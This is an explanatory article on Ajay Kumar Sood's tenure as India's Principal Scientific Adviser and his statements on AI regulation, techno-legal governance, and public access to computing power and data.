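# Ajay Kumar Sood as India's Principal Scientific Adviser: Tenure and Public Statements on AI

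## Sood's career and the adviser's role in AI policy

Ajay Kumar Sood, an Indian condensed matter physicist, has been Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) to the Government of India since April 2022. The PSA is the government's chief adviser on science and technology policy. Much of India's national policy on artificial intelligence dates from Sood's tenure. The Cabinet approved a national AI programme in March 2024, a non-binding framework for governing AI followed in November 2025, and the PSA's staff published three papers on AI policy between December 2025 and March 2026. Sood has spoken publicly about how far India should regulate AI, how to widen access to computing power and data, and whether the country should build its own models. The significance of his statements depends partly on the PSA's powers, which are narrower than the title might suggest.

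### A career in physics

Sood was born in Gwalior in 1951 and earned a master's degree in physics from Panjab University in 1972. From 1973 to 1988 he was on the staff of the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research, a government nuclear laboratory at Kalpakkam in southern India. During that time he received his doctorate from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru in 1982 and did postdoctoral work at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart from 1983 to 1985. He joined the IISc physics faculty in 1988, according to IISc's *Prof Ajay K Sood appointed as Principal Scientific Adviser*, and still holds a chair there alongside his government post.

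Much of Sood's research concerns quantum materials, solids whose electrical and optical behaviour depends on quantum effects among their electrons. The best-known example is graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Sood often uses Raman spectroscopy, in which small shifts in the colour of laser light scattered by a sample show how its atoms vibrate. The rest of his work is on soft matter, which includes colloids, gels and other materials that deform easily, as well as "active" systems in which each particle propels itself. IISc lists flocking in granular matter and bacteria-powered heat engines among his research topics.

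The "Sood Effect" is the voltage and current that appear along the direction of flow when a liquid moves over carbon nanotubes, which are graphene sheets rolled into cylinders. *Future of science in India is bright* (2025), an interview in IIT Madras's science magazine Shaastra, uses this name and reports that Sood also developed commercial applications. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Ajay Kumar Sood* credits Sood with more than 450 papers and several patents. The Royal Society elected Sood a fellow in 2015, and the American Academy made him an honorary member in 2025.

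IISc's long list of Sood's research fields does not include machine learning. His standing on AI therefore comes from his office and his general judgement as a senior scientist, and his public statements on it are not those of a specialist. His career did give him experience in running scientific bodies and advising governments. He was president of the Indian Academy of Sciences from 2010 to 2012, secretary-general of The World Academy of Sciences from 2013 to 2018, and president of the Indian National Science Academy from 2017 to 2019. He also sat on the Scientific Advisory Council to the Prime Minister under Manmohan Singh from 2009 to 2014, and on its successor under Narendra Modi from 2018 to March 2022.

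### The appointment

Sood's predecessor was K. VijayRaghavan, a biologist who became PSA in April 2018. The Wire reported in 2021 that the government had extended VijayRaghavan's tenure by one year, to 2 April 2022. His tenure ended on that date, according to India Science's *Prof Ajay Kumar Sood*. The government named a successor eighteen days later.

The personnel ministry issued an order appointing Sood for three years, which Indian Mandarins (2022) dates to 20 April 2022. The Hindu's *Ajay Kumar Sood appointed Principal Scientific Advisor* notes that the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, which the Prime Minister heads, had approved the choice. Sood was still in post on 27 October 2026, when he spoke to IANS as PSA about a forthcoming government science conference (*PM Modi's vision essential for science and technology growth*, 2026).

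### What the adviser can and cannot do

The government created the post of Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) in November 1999. The first adviser was A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, an aerospace engineer who later became President of India, and Sood is the fourth. The Office of the PSA has been under the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the ministries' work, since August 2018, according to the office's *About Office of PSA*. This position gives the adviser a reason to talk to every ministry, but no ministry to carry anything out.

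As Principal Scientific Adviser, Sood advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. His Office also brings ministries, universities, national laboratories and companies together around a technology and tries to get them to agree on a plan. He does both mainly through the Prime Minister's Science, Technology and Innovation Advisory Council (PM-STIAC), which he chairs. According to the Office, the council helps it assess where India stands in a field, work out what is holding the field back, propose interventions, draw up a roadmap and then advise the Prime Minister. The result is a recommendation, which a ministry has to take up, fund and write rules for.

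The Empowered Technology Group, one of the initiatives listed by the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, comes closer to real authority. The Cabinet set it up to "lay down, coordinate, and oversee" national policies on technologies that need a lot of money and people. It covers government purchases and government-funded research, so it could matter a good deal for a large public purchase of computing equipment, for example, but it gives the adviser no authority over what private companies do with AI.

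The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) makes binding rules for the digital economy and runs the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme that the Cabinet approved on 7 March 2024. The mission covers computing power, data, models, skills and safety. It builds a shared pool of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most used to train and run AI models) through partnerships with private firms, keeps a platform for non-personal datasets, and supports Indian developers of large models. It is also meant to attract talent and steer risk capital towards start-ups. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes all this under the heading of PM-STIAC, so a casual visitor could easily conclude, wrongly, that Sood runs the mission. The adviser can urge that the pool should grow or that universities should get cheaper access, but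 cannot allocate GPU time or pick start-ups for funding.

Sood has described a similar limit when discussing research budgets, which other people decide. When Shaastra's interviewer asked how science competes with other claims on public money, Sood called it "a zero-sum game" and added, "How the priorities get decided depends on the policies of the government." He said India's total spending on research and development has stayed at roughly 0.7% of GDP, with industry contributing about 35% of it, and that "everyone would like to see it going higher."

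The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 gave the PSA a further role in AI, as chair of an AI Governance Group that coordinates the ministries, Public TV (2026) reported. As chair, Sood can set an agenda and press for consistency among ministries, but the ministries and the sector regulators keep their own legal powers.

### What Sood inherited on AI

PM-STIAC named AI as one of its missions in October 2018, when VijayRaghavan was PSA. His office announced nine missions the following March, including AI, quantum technology, deep-ocean exploration and waste. A separate mission on natural language translation shows how the system works when it succeeds. The council picked the subject and MeitY built the programme, now called Bhashini, which produces speech and text datasets and translation models for Indian languages.

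Sood knew this agenda as a member of the council, which he joined in 2018, the year it chose AI. But his membership is weak evidence of what he argued there, and the credit or blame for the choice belongs to the whole council.

The government published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* the same year. The strategy concentrated on uses of AI in particular sectors and proposed an "AI commons", a shared public stock of standardised datasets, tools and platforms that government and industry would build together. Seven years later, the first of the three staff papers, *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), cited that proposal as support for treating data, computing power and models as shared public utilities. One of the ideas most closely tied to the Office under Sood was therefore official thinking before he arrived, so a fair account of his influence has to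 exclude it.

Sood does not seem to have begun with AI either. Invest India's *Prof. Ajay Sood Appointed as the New Principal Scientific Advisor*, a notice from the national investment agency, summarises an early interview he gave to the Indian Express. He discussed a central policy for future vaccines, the government's 75,000-crore-rupee (750-billion-rupee) semiconductor programme, and what he called the "ease of doing science". He meant doing for researchers what simpler business rules do for companies, so that more of their work would lead to start-ups. The summary does not mention AI, but it is short and may have left it out.

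By May 2025 AI had moved up the list. When Shaastra asked about the next decade, Sood named AI and quantum technology as the two cutting-edge fields in physical science that are "here to stay for another 50 years", and described high-performance computing as an integral part of AI. He also said that collaboration between academia, industry and government would give India "technological sovereignty", a phrase relevant to the later argument over Indian-built models. But he gave AI only a few sentences in an answer that also covered gene therapy, fertilisers, green hydrogen and fusion. In October 2026 he singled out cell and gene therapy to IANS as the frontier in medicine, and the report of that conversation does not mention AI. The PSA's brief covers all of science, and AI is a smaller part of it than a report on his AI views may suggest.

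### Three kinds of evidence, and what each will bear

The best evidence for Sood's views is what he has said or signed. There is a fair amount of it, but much is brief and comes from launches and conferences, where officials seldom volunteer doubts. For instance, when the Office released its paper on AI governance on 23 January 2026, Sood said that the Office's techno-legal approach puts "legal, technical, and institutional safeguards" into AI systems at the design stage, a remark that Public TV reproduced from the Office's social media account. The approach builds legal requirements into how an AI system is designed and run, so that technical controls help to enforce the law. The remark shows that Sood favours the idea, but he did not specify in it which safeguards should be compulsory, who would check them, or what should happen to a developer who leaves them out.

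A serving adviser's public remarks are also limited because his most important advice goes to the Prime Minister in private, and in public he speaks as a member of the government. Sood told IANS that Modi's support was "absolutely essential" and that "we have been inspired by his vision and guided by it". Someone in that position will rarely publicly disagree with government policy, so silence on a point does not imply agreement. Remarks that go beyond or qualify the official line deserve more attention than those that repeat it.

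Committee reports, chiefly the India AI Governance Guidelines, have more official standing than anything Sood says in an interview, and it is fair to ask someone who oversees a committee to defend what it produces. But a committee's text is a compromise among its members. It is good evidence of what Sood was prepared to stand behind, though it doesn't reliably show that he would have chosen a given sentence or gone no further than the committee did.

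The white paper series contains the most detail but is the weakest evidence about Sood personally. It has three parts, *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (December 2025), *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework* (January 2026) and *Advancing Indigenous Foundation Models* (March 2026). A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Office describes the papers as explanatory briefs meant to stimulate discussion, and attaches a disclaimer to the whole series that the views in them "should not be construed as formal policy positions of the Office".

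Animesh Jain, a Senior Policy Fellow (Adjunct) in the Office, wrote the first paper. In the acknowledgements, Jain thanks Preeti Banzal, an adviser on the permanent staff, Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog, and colleagues from the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit that builds shared digital platforms, but does not mention Sood. Jain states that the views are not necessarily those of the reviewers or their institutions. Jain also credits the IndiaAI Mission, which another part of government runs, in footnotes for some of the figures on computing power and support for start-ups.

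It would be too strict to dismiss the papers because of the disclaimer. They carry the name of the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser and often use the language of settled policy. The March 2026 paper, for example, states that developing indigenous foundation models "is a strategic priority". The press has read them the same way. IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance* presented the January paper as an outline of "India's approach". Sood also publicly endorsed that paper's central idea on the day it came out.

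It is reasonable to credit a white paper's argument to its author, or to the Office's staff where no author is known, and to call it Sood's view only where he has said the same thing himself. He has done so for the techno-legal approach, at least in outline. Specific proposals on subsidies, datasets or model funding can be attributed to him only if he has endorsed each one himself.

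## Regulating AI without a general AI law

India has no general law on AI. For most of Sood's tenure, the government held that it did not need one yet because regulators could apply existing law, companies could make voluntary commitments, and technical controls could handle some of the enforcement. Sood discusses technical controls in most of his statements on regulation. The government's position began to change in the spring of 2026, when officials started talking about a single legal framework for AI companies. By July, the government's top IT official was saying that the time for a separate law had probably come.

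### Sood's statements on regulation

In February 2025 Sood told reporters in Indore that the government's AI rules would not hinder innovation. He described Indian policy as neither very strict like Europe's nor completely open like America's, according to ThePrint's *AI regulation policies won't hinder innovation* (2025). The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on the systems it classes as riskiest, while the United States has relied largely on voluntary commitments. Sood said the government would act against any model that broke Indian law through "criminal acts like deep fake or impersonation", and that a techno-legal approach, which builds safeguards into a system's design, would prevent violations and protect people's data. He did not mention licences or official approval before a model's release.

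At Carnegie India's technology summit that April, Sood argued for techno-legal, sector-specific rules. Under that model, a bank regulator would deal with AI in lending and a medical body with AI in diagnosis.

In December 2025, Sood told a roundtable that India was ready to adopt the techno-legal approach. His Office held the event with the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras and iSPIRT, a technology think tank that promotes shared digital infrastructure. According to Free Press Journal's *India Ready To Adopt Techno-Legal Approach To AI Governance* (2025), he also asked participants to evaluate all plausible ways of creating such a framework, which suggests that the government had settled on the idea before the design. The participants discussed how to regulate systems that can respond differently to the same input, so that passing a test once proves little. The moderators also warned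 that stronger privacy protection can make a system perform worse.

In January 2026 Sood spoke by video to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. IANS's *India is pursuing trust-based AI governance vision* summarised his message as favouring trust, inclusion and safeguards over rigid regulation. He said the techno-legal approach "enables innovation at scale while mitigating risks", repeating almost word for word a line from the government's AI guidelines of two months earlier. The speech is better evidence of the government's position than of Sood's own views.

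At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, Sood called AI a double-edged sword and said that children need specific safeguards. He went further than in his earlier remarks by singling out a group for whom general principles may not be enough.

Over the year, Sood's emphasis shifted from reassuring innovators to trust, and then to a particular group at risk, but he kept to the techno-legal idea throughout. In his Indore, roundtable and CSIS remarks, he neither called for a general AI law nor ruled one out.

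### How the Guidelines came about

*India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, stated that India did not need a general AI law. Work on the Guidelines began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group on AI chaired by the PSA. The group formed a subcommittee on governance that included Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of iSPIRT. MeitY published the subcommittee's draft report in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions from companies, universities, think tanks, public bodies and individuals. In July 2025 it appointed a committee under Ravindran to review the comments and redraft the text. According to MeitY, Sood formally unveiled the Guidelines that November.

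Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma also sat on the redrafting committee, so people who had written the first draft helped judge the objections to it. This kept the work consistent, but it also means that the number of submissions shows little about how much outsiders changed the text. The other members came from the ministries, the IndiaAI Mission, NITI Aayog and a law firm, and none represented a consumer or civil-liberties organisation. Sood was not a member. His responsibility comes from chairing the group that commissioned the draft and from putting his name to the final version.

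In his preface, Sood calls AI a "dual-use technology" and lists deepfakes, misinformation, biased algorithms and threats to national security among its risks. He endorses a techno-legal framework supported by voluntary measures and by digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared public systems such as India's identity and payment platforms. He also endorses seven principles that the committee adapted from a report for the Reserve Bank of India. The most contentious is "Innovation over Restraint", which the committee defines as a tie-breaker that puts responsible innovation before caution when all other things are equal. This is milder than the slogan, but that condition is seldom met in disputes over risky products.

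The committee concludes that India does not need an AI law "at this stage". Sood supported the document as a whole, but the preface does not discuss whether India needs one.

### What the committee left voluntary

The committee argues that existing law already applies to many AI harms. Prosecutors can use the Information Technology Act and the criminal code against someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers the use of personal data to train a model without consent. The committee says regulators should enforce the rules in their own sectors, which they know, and avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they find these necessary.

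Beyond existing law, the committee asks companies to adopt codes of practice, publish reports on the risks of their systems and look for technical ways to reduce those risks. Companies that do so could get public certification, technical help or access to a "sandbox", a supervised trial with some legal immunity. The committee concedes that voluntary measures have no legal force, so it relies on reputation, pressure from competitors and scrutiny by regulators and parliamentary committees. It expects some of the measures to become compulsory as the industry matures.

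A few recommendations are firmer. The committee wants the government to mandate complaints procedures and to require human oversight where AI could disrupt critical infrastructure. It wants liability to depend on a company's role in the supply chain, how risky the system is and how much care the company took. All of this still needs a ministry, a regulator or Parliament to act, because the Guidelines are not legally binding.

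The committee also proposed creating an AI Governance Group, chaired by the PSA, to coordinate the ministries and regulators, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the group. It suggested that the AI Safety Institute, which already existed under the IndiaAI Mission, test systems, draft standards and advise regulators. The committee did not propose any power to make developers submit models for testing.

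Finally, the committee wanted a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report harm confidentially and without facing penalties, and officials would use the reports to decide which risks need rules. Aviation regulators have long used similar schemes, because people are more likely to hide mistakes if they expect to be punished for them.

### Turning a legal duty into a technical control

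The Office of the PSA set out the techno-legal approach in detail in a January 2026 white paper, which is not a formal statement of the Office's position. According to a summary by Independent Directors Databank (2026), the paper argues that traditional "command-and-control" law is insufficient because AI systems adapt, spread quickly and cross borders. Bansal (2026), in *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*, interprets this as a case for building controls into AI systems and tying them to existing law instead of passing one general statute.

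The proposal applies controls at five stages of a system's life, beginning with data collection. Automated checks test whether the system meets a requirement, and audit trails record what it did so that someone can later establish who was responsible, according to the law firm AMLEGALS's summary, *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"*. Other controls include privacy tools and "AI firewalls", according to DSCI's *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* (2026). An AI firewall typically screens a model's inputs and outputs.

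India already has a working system for consent to the use of personal data, which makes consent the best test of the idea. The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) lets people share their records through consent tokens, which are digital records of permission. Suppose a lender wants a customer's statements from another bank. The lender sends a request, the customer agrees, and the system issues a token. The other bank's software releases the statements only if the token is valid. The system therefore enforces the rule against sharing without consent on every request, before any harm occurs, and keeps a record. A fine can be imposed only after somebody discovers a breach.

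The first version of DEPA has operated in finance since 2021, according to iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*. A newer version lets one institution run a model on a customer's data without seeing the data. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* reports more than two million such computations in banking, financial services and insurance within two weeks. That is decent evidence that the technology can work at scale, but no evidence that customers understood what they had agreed to. iSPIRT is also an interested party, because its co-founder helped to draft the Guidelines, which use DEPA as their main example.

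The token also has limits that better engineering will not remove. It proves that the customer agreed, but a person who badly needs a loan may agree to anything. A developer who copies personal data from public websites never has to ask for a token. If the lender trains a model on properly shared data and the model then rejects applicants from poor districts, every token will still be valid. The committee acknowledges this last limit, noting that DEPA has a limited role once a model is trained.

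Even the privacy tools require a policy choice that the law leaves open. Differential privacy, one tool the roundtable discussed, adds random noise to a computation so that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε protects each person better but requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. Engineers can enforce any chosen ε, but a statute that requires "reasonable" protection does not specify one. Under a voluntary scheme, the company will usually make that policy choice.

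Deepfakes are even harder to regulate. A watermark can show that an image came from a particular AI tool, but someone who means to deceive can remove it or choose a tool that doesn't add one, so a missing watermark doesn't show that an image is real. The committee acknowledges that malicious actors can bypass these methods and that tracing content back to people endangers privacy. Once a fake video is circulating, the victim needs a platform to take it down and perhaps a court to award damages.

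Technical controls therefore work best where everyone must pass through the same checkpoint and a machine can recognise a breach. Sood's claim in Indore that the approach would prevent legal violations was too broad. The committee's version is easier to defend because it treats the controls as support for law and also calls for audits and sector rules. The white paper also lists unsolved problems, including how to distinguish an AI system's users from its subjects, according to Vision IAS's *White Paper on 'Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework'* (2026). For example, a job applicant rejected by an employer's software is a subject and may never learn that AI was involved.

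### The case for a binding law

The disagreement is about whether existing law and technical controls can together prevent most harm and give victims a remedy. Pavan Duggal, an Indian cyber-law specialist, thinks they cannot. *India Urged to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty* (Chundawat, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he called for strict regulation to protect national security and human rights, including laws for "agentic" AI, meaning systems that take actions with little supervision. An obvious argument for binding rules is that the companies most likely to cause harm have the least reason to adopt voluntary measures.

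Much of the evidence for gaps in existing law comes from the Guidelines themselves. The Information Technology Act of 2000 defines online "intermediaries" broadly enough to include search engines and cyber cafes, and generally does not hold them liable for what their users post. The committee thinks this immunity would not protect many systems that generate content themselves, but it leaves open how far their developers are liable and recommends amending the Act. It also wants a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because an AI model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. The data protection law that the committee relies on to govern AI training was not yet in force when it wrote the Guidelines. Nearly a year later, MeitY was still advertising a "readiness workshop" on that law for 30 October 2026.

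Judges have had to fill some of the gaps. Verma and Luthra (2026), discussing cloned voices and fabricated videos in *Regulation By Injunction*, argue that AI reached the Indian courts before the law had fully decided how to govern it. An injunction can help a person quickly, but mainly those who can pay for a lawyer, and it gives developers no guidance for future cases. Courts are also reluctant to write general rules. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use* that in August 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a plea for guidelines on how the central and state governments use AI. It asked the central government, whose own use of AI the petitioner wanted to restrain, to consider the request.

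Another problem is that the committee wants rules to follow evidence of actual harm but expects much of that evidence to come from voluntary measures and incident reports. If companies report little, officials will see little harm and have little reason to require more. The promise of no penalties makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, still in confidence, would be a modest fix and would not need a licensing system.

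The government's best reply is that it can act faster by changing existing rules than by drafting a statute, and that it has already done so. In February 2026 it amended the IT rules to define AI-generated content and to require platforms to remove such content within three hours once a court or a competent authority flags it. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported that the rules exempt routine editing and good-faith educational work. These duties are binding, and the government adopted them about three months after the Guidelines and without an AI Act. But they also support the critics, because the government chose compulsion over voluntary codes for the harm that the committee had called "a growing menace to society". The removal duty also falls on platforms after someone has complained, and does little about the developer of the tool.

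The sector route has been slower. The telecom regulator published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in its industry on 30 October 2026 (Rai, 2026, *TRAI & AI*), almost a year after the national Guidelines. On Sood's concern about children, the committee had observed that recommendation systems can put engagement ahead of a child's well-being, and suggested that India could lead in building technical safeguards. On this issue, though, it formally recommended only a risk framework that takes vulnerable groups into account.

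### The new coordinating group and the turn towards a law

The committee had proposed an AI Governance Group chaired by the PSA, and Public TV had described him as its chair. MeitY's order of 13 April 2026 instead created an AI Governance and Economic Group chaired by the IT minister, with the junior IT minister as vice-chair and the PSA as an ordinary member. *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) takes six of the group's nine tasks almost word for word from the Guidelines. The other three concern a ten-year plan for deploying AI, decisions about which uses to allow or defer, and AI's effect on jobs.

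IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* calls it India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across government. Having a minister as chair gives it more weight than an adviser could, but the ministry responsible for promoting AI now also leads its oversight, and Sood is only one of ten members. The committee wanted sector regulators included, but they are not listed as members, which is odd because the policy depends on them to enforce it.

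Within weeks, unnamed senior officials were saying that the group would push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including language model developers (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). In June the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the IT law predated the rapid rise of AI and that a new legal framework might be needed. In July Krishnan, who had signed the foreword to the Guidelines eight months earlier, told reporters that existing rules had been adequate so far but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer. Vaishnaw went further in October, saying that AI's risks now warrant a law (EconoTimes, 2026, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*).

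This is a quick change but not quite a reversal, because the committee had qualified its position with "at this stage" and its long-term plan included new laws for emerging risks. The techno-legal approach that Sood favours has also survived. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw as saying that legislation alone could not govern AI and that "we have to bring a techno-legal solution". Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the planned paper as the foundation of a techno-legal regulatory framework. The minister now presents technical controls as part of a general law, though they had earlier been part of the case for doing without one.

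It is less clear how much the new group has been involved in this. Vaishnaw said his own department would produce the consultation paper, and promised it by early November. It had still not appeared on 6 December, and MeitY blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Until a law passes, people harmed by AI systems in India have to rely on the older statutes, the February rules and the courts.

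## Public access to computing power and data

Sood made his fullest public remarks on sharing AI resources in his January 2026 address to CSIS. According to IANS, he said India had made subsidised high-performance computing available to start-ups, researchers and universities, and that its national data platform held thousands of datasets and models. He wanted countries to share computing power, data and foundation models so that these would not be "concentrated in a few geographies or companies" and each country could build systems suited to its own languages and public services. In IANS's account, he did not say how large India's public pool of chips should be, who should get priority or how long the subsidy should last. Most of the detail is in Jain's December 2025 white paper.

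### The white paper's figures, a year on

Jain starts his case by writing that India "hosts" nearly 20% of the world's data but has only 3% of its data centre capacity. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie India essay collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*, repeat both percentages but write that India *generates* the data. That makes more sense, since a country with 3% of data centre capacity could hardly host a fifth of the data. Even then, the gap is a poor guide to India's AI needs, because data centres do a great deal besides AI. A more useful comparison, in a footnote to Jain's paper, is that India has less than 5% of the world's AI-optimised computing power, while the United States and China together have over 70%.

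When Jain wrote, the IndiaAI Mission's public portal offered more than 38,000 GPUs and 1,050 TPUs, which are Google's AI chips. In February 2026 the IT minister promised another 20,000 GPUs "in the coming weeks", according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026), and Singh and colleagues report a target of 100,000 by the end of the year. Progress since then seems slow, and the target now looks out of reach. The official count in March was 38,231, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity jumps 4-fold since 2020 to 1,500 MW*, and in October the ministry was still running a bidding round for 10,000 more.

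Jain also described a secure cluster of 3,000 next-generation GPUs, then under construction, for sovereign and strategic uses. By August 2026 the government had ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (roughly a billion billion calculations a second) for a government data centre in Delhi, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The two may be the same project.

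AIKosh, the mission's platform for datasets and models, has grown much faster. Jain counted 5,722 datasets and 251 models in December 2025. By 2 August 2026 the platform had 13,970 datasets, 329 models, 26,951 registered users and 55,706 downloads, according to IMPRI's *Accessing AI Data*. Downloads per item fell from between four and five in December to about four, so the catalogue has grown somewhat faster than its use. The number of datasets is a crude measure, because a large collection of speech recordings and a small table each count as one.

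### What a month of GPU time buys

Jain says the portal charges less than Rs 100 (a little over a US dollar) per GPU-hour, compared with more than Rs 200 globally. By March, the government was quoting an average of Rs 65, about a third of the global average.

These prices come from competitive bids plus a subsidy. After three rounds of bidding, the lowest bids averaged about Rs 115 an hour, and about Rs 140 for Nvidia's high-end H100 chip, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government then pays up to 40% of the cost for approved projects, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026), an IISc research group whose project has support from Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing. With the full subsidy, an H100 would cost about Rs 84 an hour, so the Rs 65 average seems to reflect cheaper chips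 as well as the subsidy.

A start-up that would otherwise have rented from an Indian company also saves less than the official comparison suggests. The Centre found that international cloud companies charged $3.67 to $4.10 an hour for an A100, an older Nvidia chip, while the Indian provider E2E Networks listed one at about Rs 180, roughly half as much.

Renting 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours, would cost about Rs 4.7 crore (one crore is ten million) at Rs 65 an hour, Rs 7.2 crore at Rs 100 and Rs 14.4 crore at Rs 200. Buying 1,000 GPUs would cost Rs 500–800 crore, according to *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity beyond 100000*, so a month's rental at Rs 65 an hour costs about 1% of the purchase price.

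By a rough calculation, the team could use that month to train a respectable mid-sized model, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on nearly six trillion tokens, or word fragments. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normal for training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that, which comes to about 10^24 operations over 720,000 hours. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Adapting an existing open model to Indian court documents, for example, would take only a small fraction of the time.

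It would not be enough for a frontier model. The Centre for Society and Policy says a single frontier training run can require 10,000–20,000 GPUs. A three-month run of that size would use 22–43 million GPU-hours, 30 to 60 times as many as the team's month, and would cost Rs 216–432 crore even at Rs 100 per GPU-hour. Failed experiments, later rounds of training and serving the finished model to users would cost extra.

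### Directories first, exchanges later

Jain's main proposal is to organise AI resources along the lines of India's digital public infrastructure (DPI). India's payment system works across banks because the banks all follow one technical standard, and Jain wants common standards to do something similar for data and chips.

The first phase would be limited to directories and registries of what is available, standard descriptions of datasets, and common procedures for requesting access. A researcher at a small college who needs Tamil speech recordings and forty GPUs could then look for both in one place. Later phases would add federated access, in which data stays with its owner and approved software works on it there. A hospital could let an outside team train a model on its scans without handing over copies. Jain's example is the state of Telangana, whose data exchange is meant to offer 2,000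 AI-ready datasets by 2030. He also suggests coordinated exchanges for computing power, which could send a job to whichever provider had free chips.

Jain acknowledges that the scheme needs consistent standards, good descriptions of the data and capable staff to oversee many separate owners. A badly designed access system could create new bottlenecks or shut out the small institutions it is supposed to help. Privacy and security also matter more as use grows. He therefore presents DPI as a complement to private infrastructure and warns against expecting it to solve every problem.

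The approach suits data better than chips, because many people can download the same dataset but a GPU-hour can be used only once. Large training runs also need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over very fast connections, usually at a single site. Combining 500 idle GPUs at each of 14 companies into one 7,000-GPU machine would therefore be difficult. An exchange could still use idle hours for small jobs, which most of the portal's users seem to have.

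Some of this work may be starting. In August 2026 IndiaAI signed agreements with bodies including the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure and the EkStep Foundation, whose staff had advised on Jain's paper, according to SuperKalam's *IndiaAI Mission Organises Workshop on AIKosh to Strengthen India's AI-Ready Data Ecosystem* (2026).

### Spare chips and long queues

By November 2025 the mission had allocated 22,754 of more than 34,000 GPUs, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. This suggests that total capacity was not the main limit on the public pool. The 194 users included 62 researchers and academic institutions, 55 start-ups and small businesses, and 42 government bodies.

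The later figures look weaker. In August 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, totalling 9.3 million GPU-hours, ANI reported. The whole pool could supply that in about ten days. The average project received about 39,000 hours, or 55 GPUs for a month. The total may leave out the larger grants to companies building foundation models, and if so it understates use considerably. But in October a senior official told Business Standard that "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government was likely to encourage the pool's suppliers to sell time to customers anywhere in the world until Indian demand rose.

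Two weeks later, the same newspaper, Business Standard, reported a GPU shortage in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). It said Indian companies were waiting three to four months for the chips, and the co-founder of the payments company Juspay had been told to expect three to six. A republished version, Kawale and Srivastav (2026), *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind*, adds that the main makers of the high-bandwidth memory used with GPUs had already committed their 2026 supply.

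Both accounts can be true, because the waiting times are for chips ordered on the open market. A portal that approves individual projects probably doesn't suit a company that wants to control its own hardware for years. The portal's rules may also deter applicants. Established researchers can automatically get up to 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU-hours (about four days' use of all 50) if chips are available, but only at the unsubsidised price. Anyone who wants more, or wants the subsidy, must wait for a committee that reviews applications in batches and judges them on national importance, social benefit and the team's experience. Neither the Centre nor ANI reports how long approval takes, which would best show whether the procedure is the problem.

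People could use the spare chips to run finished models. Digital Watch's *India's AI Future Sovereign Infrastructure and Innovation at Scale* reports that Sunil Gupta, head of Yotta Data Services, one of the pool's suppliers, proposed this at the February summit, with a subsidy for the first round of uses. Gupta has a commercial interest in the idea, but it would help start-ups that can afford to build a product and then struggle to pay for running it. A temporary subsidy could become hard to withdraw once a public service depends on it.

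For small research projects, then, access looks like the tighter limit. Frontier developers face a shortage of capacity that better procedures will not fix.

### Private investment and the limits of a shared pool

The main argument for relying on private investment is its scale. The mission's entire computing budget is Rs 4,563 crore, or about $500 million. Singh and colleagues report that Reliance Industries has pledged $110 billion over seven years for AI data centres, and Adani Enterprises $100 billion by 2035. Much of this money may never arrive, but even a tenth of either pledge would far exceed the public budget.

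The government largely accepts this argument. S. Krishnan, the top official at MeitY, said at the February summit, "Instead of directly subsidizing data centers, we have chosen to subsidize access", according to Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*. Private companies buy the chips, and the state helps selected users rent them. Jain's position is similar. More private data centres alone would not help a university department that cannot pay commercial rates, so there is a reasonable case for both expanding private capacity and subsidising access.

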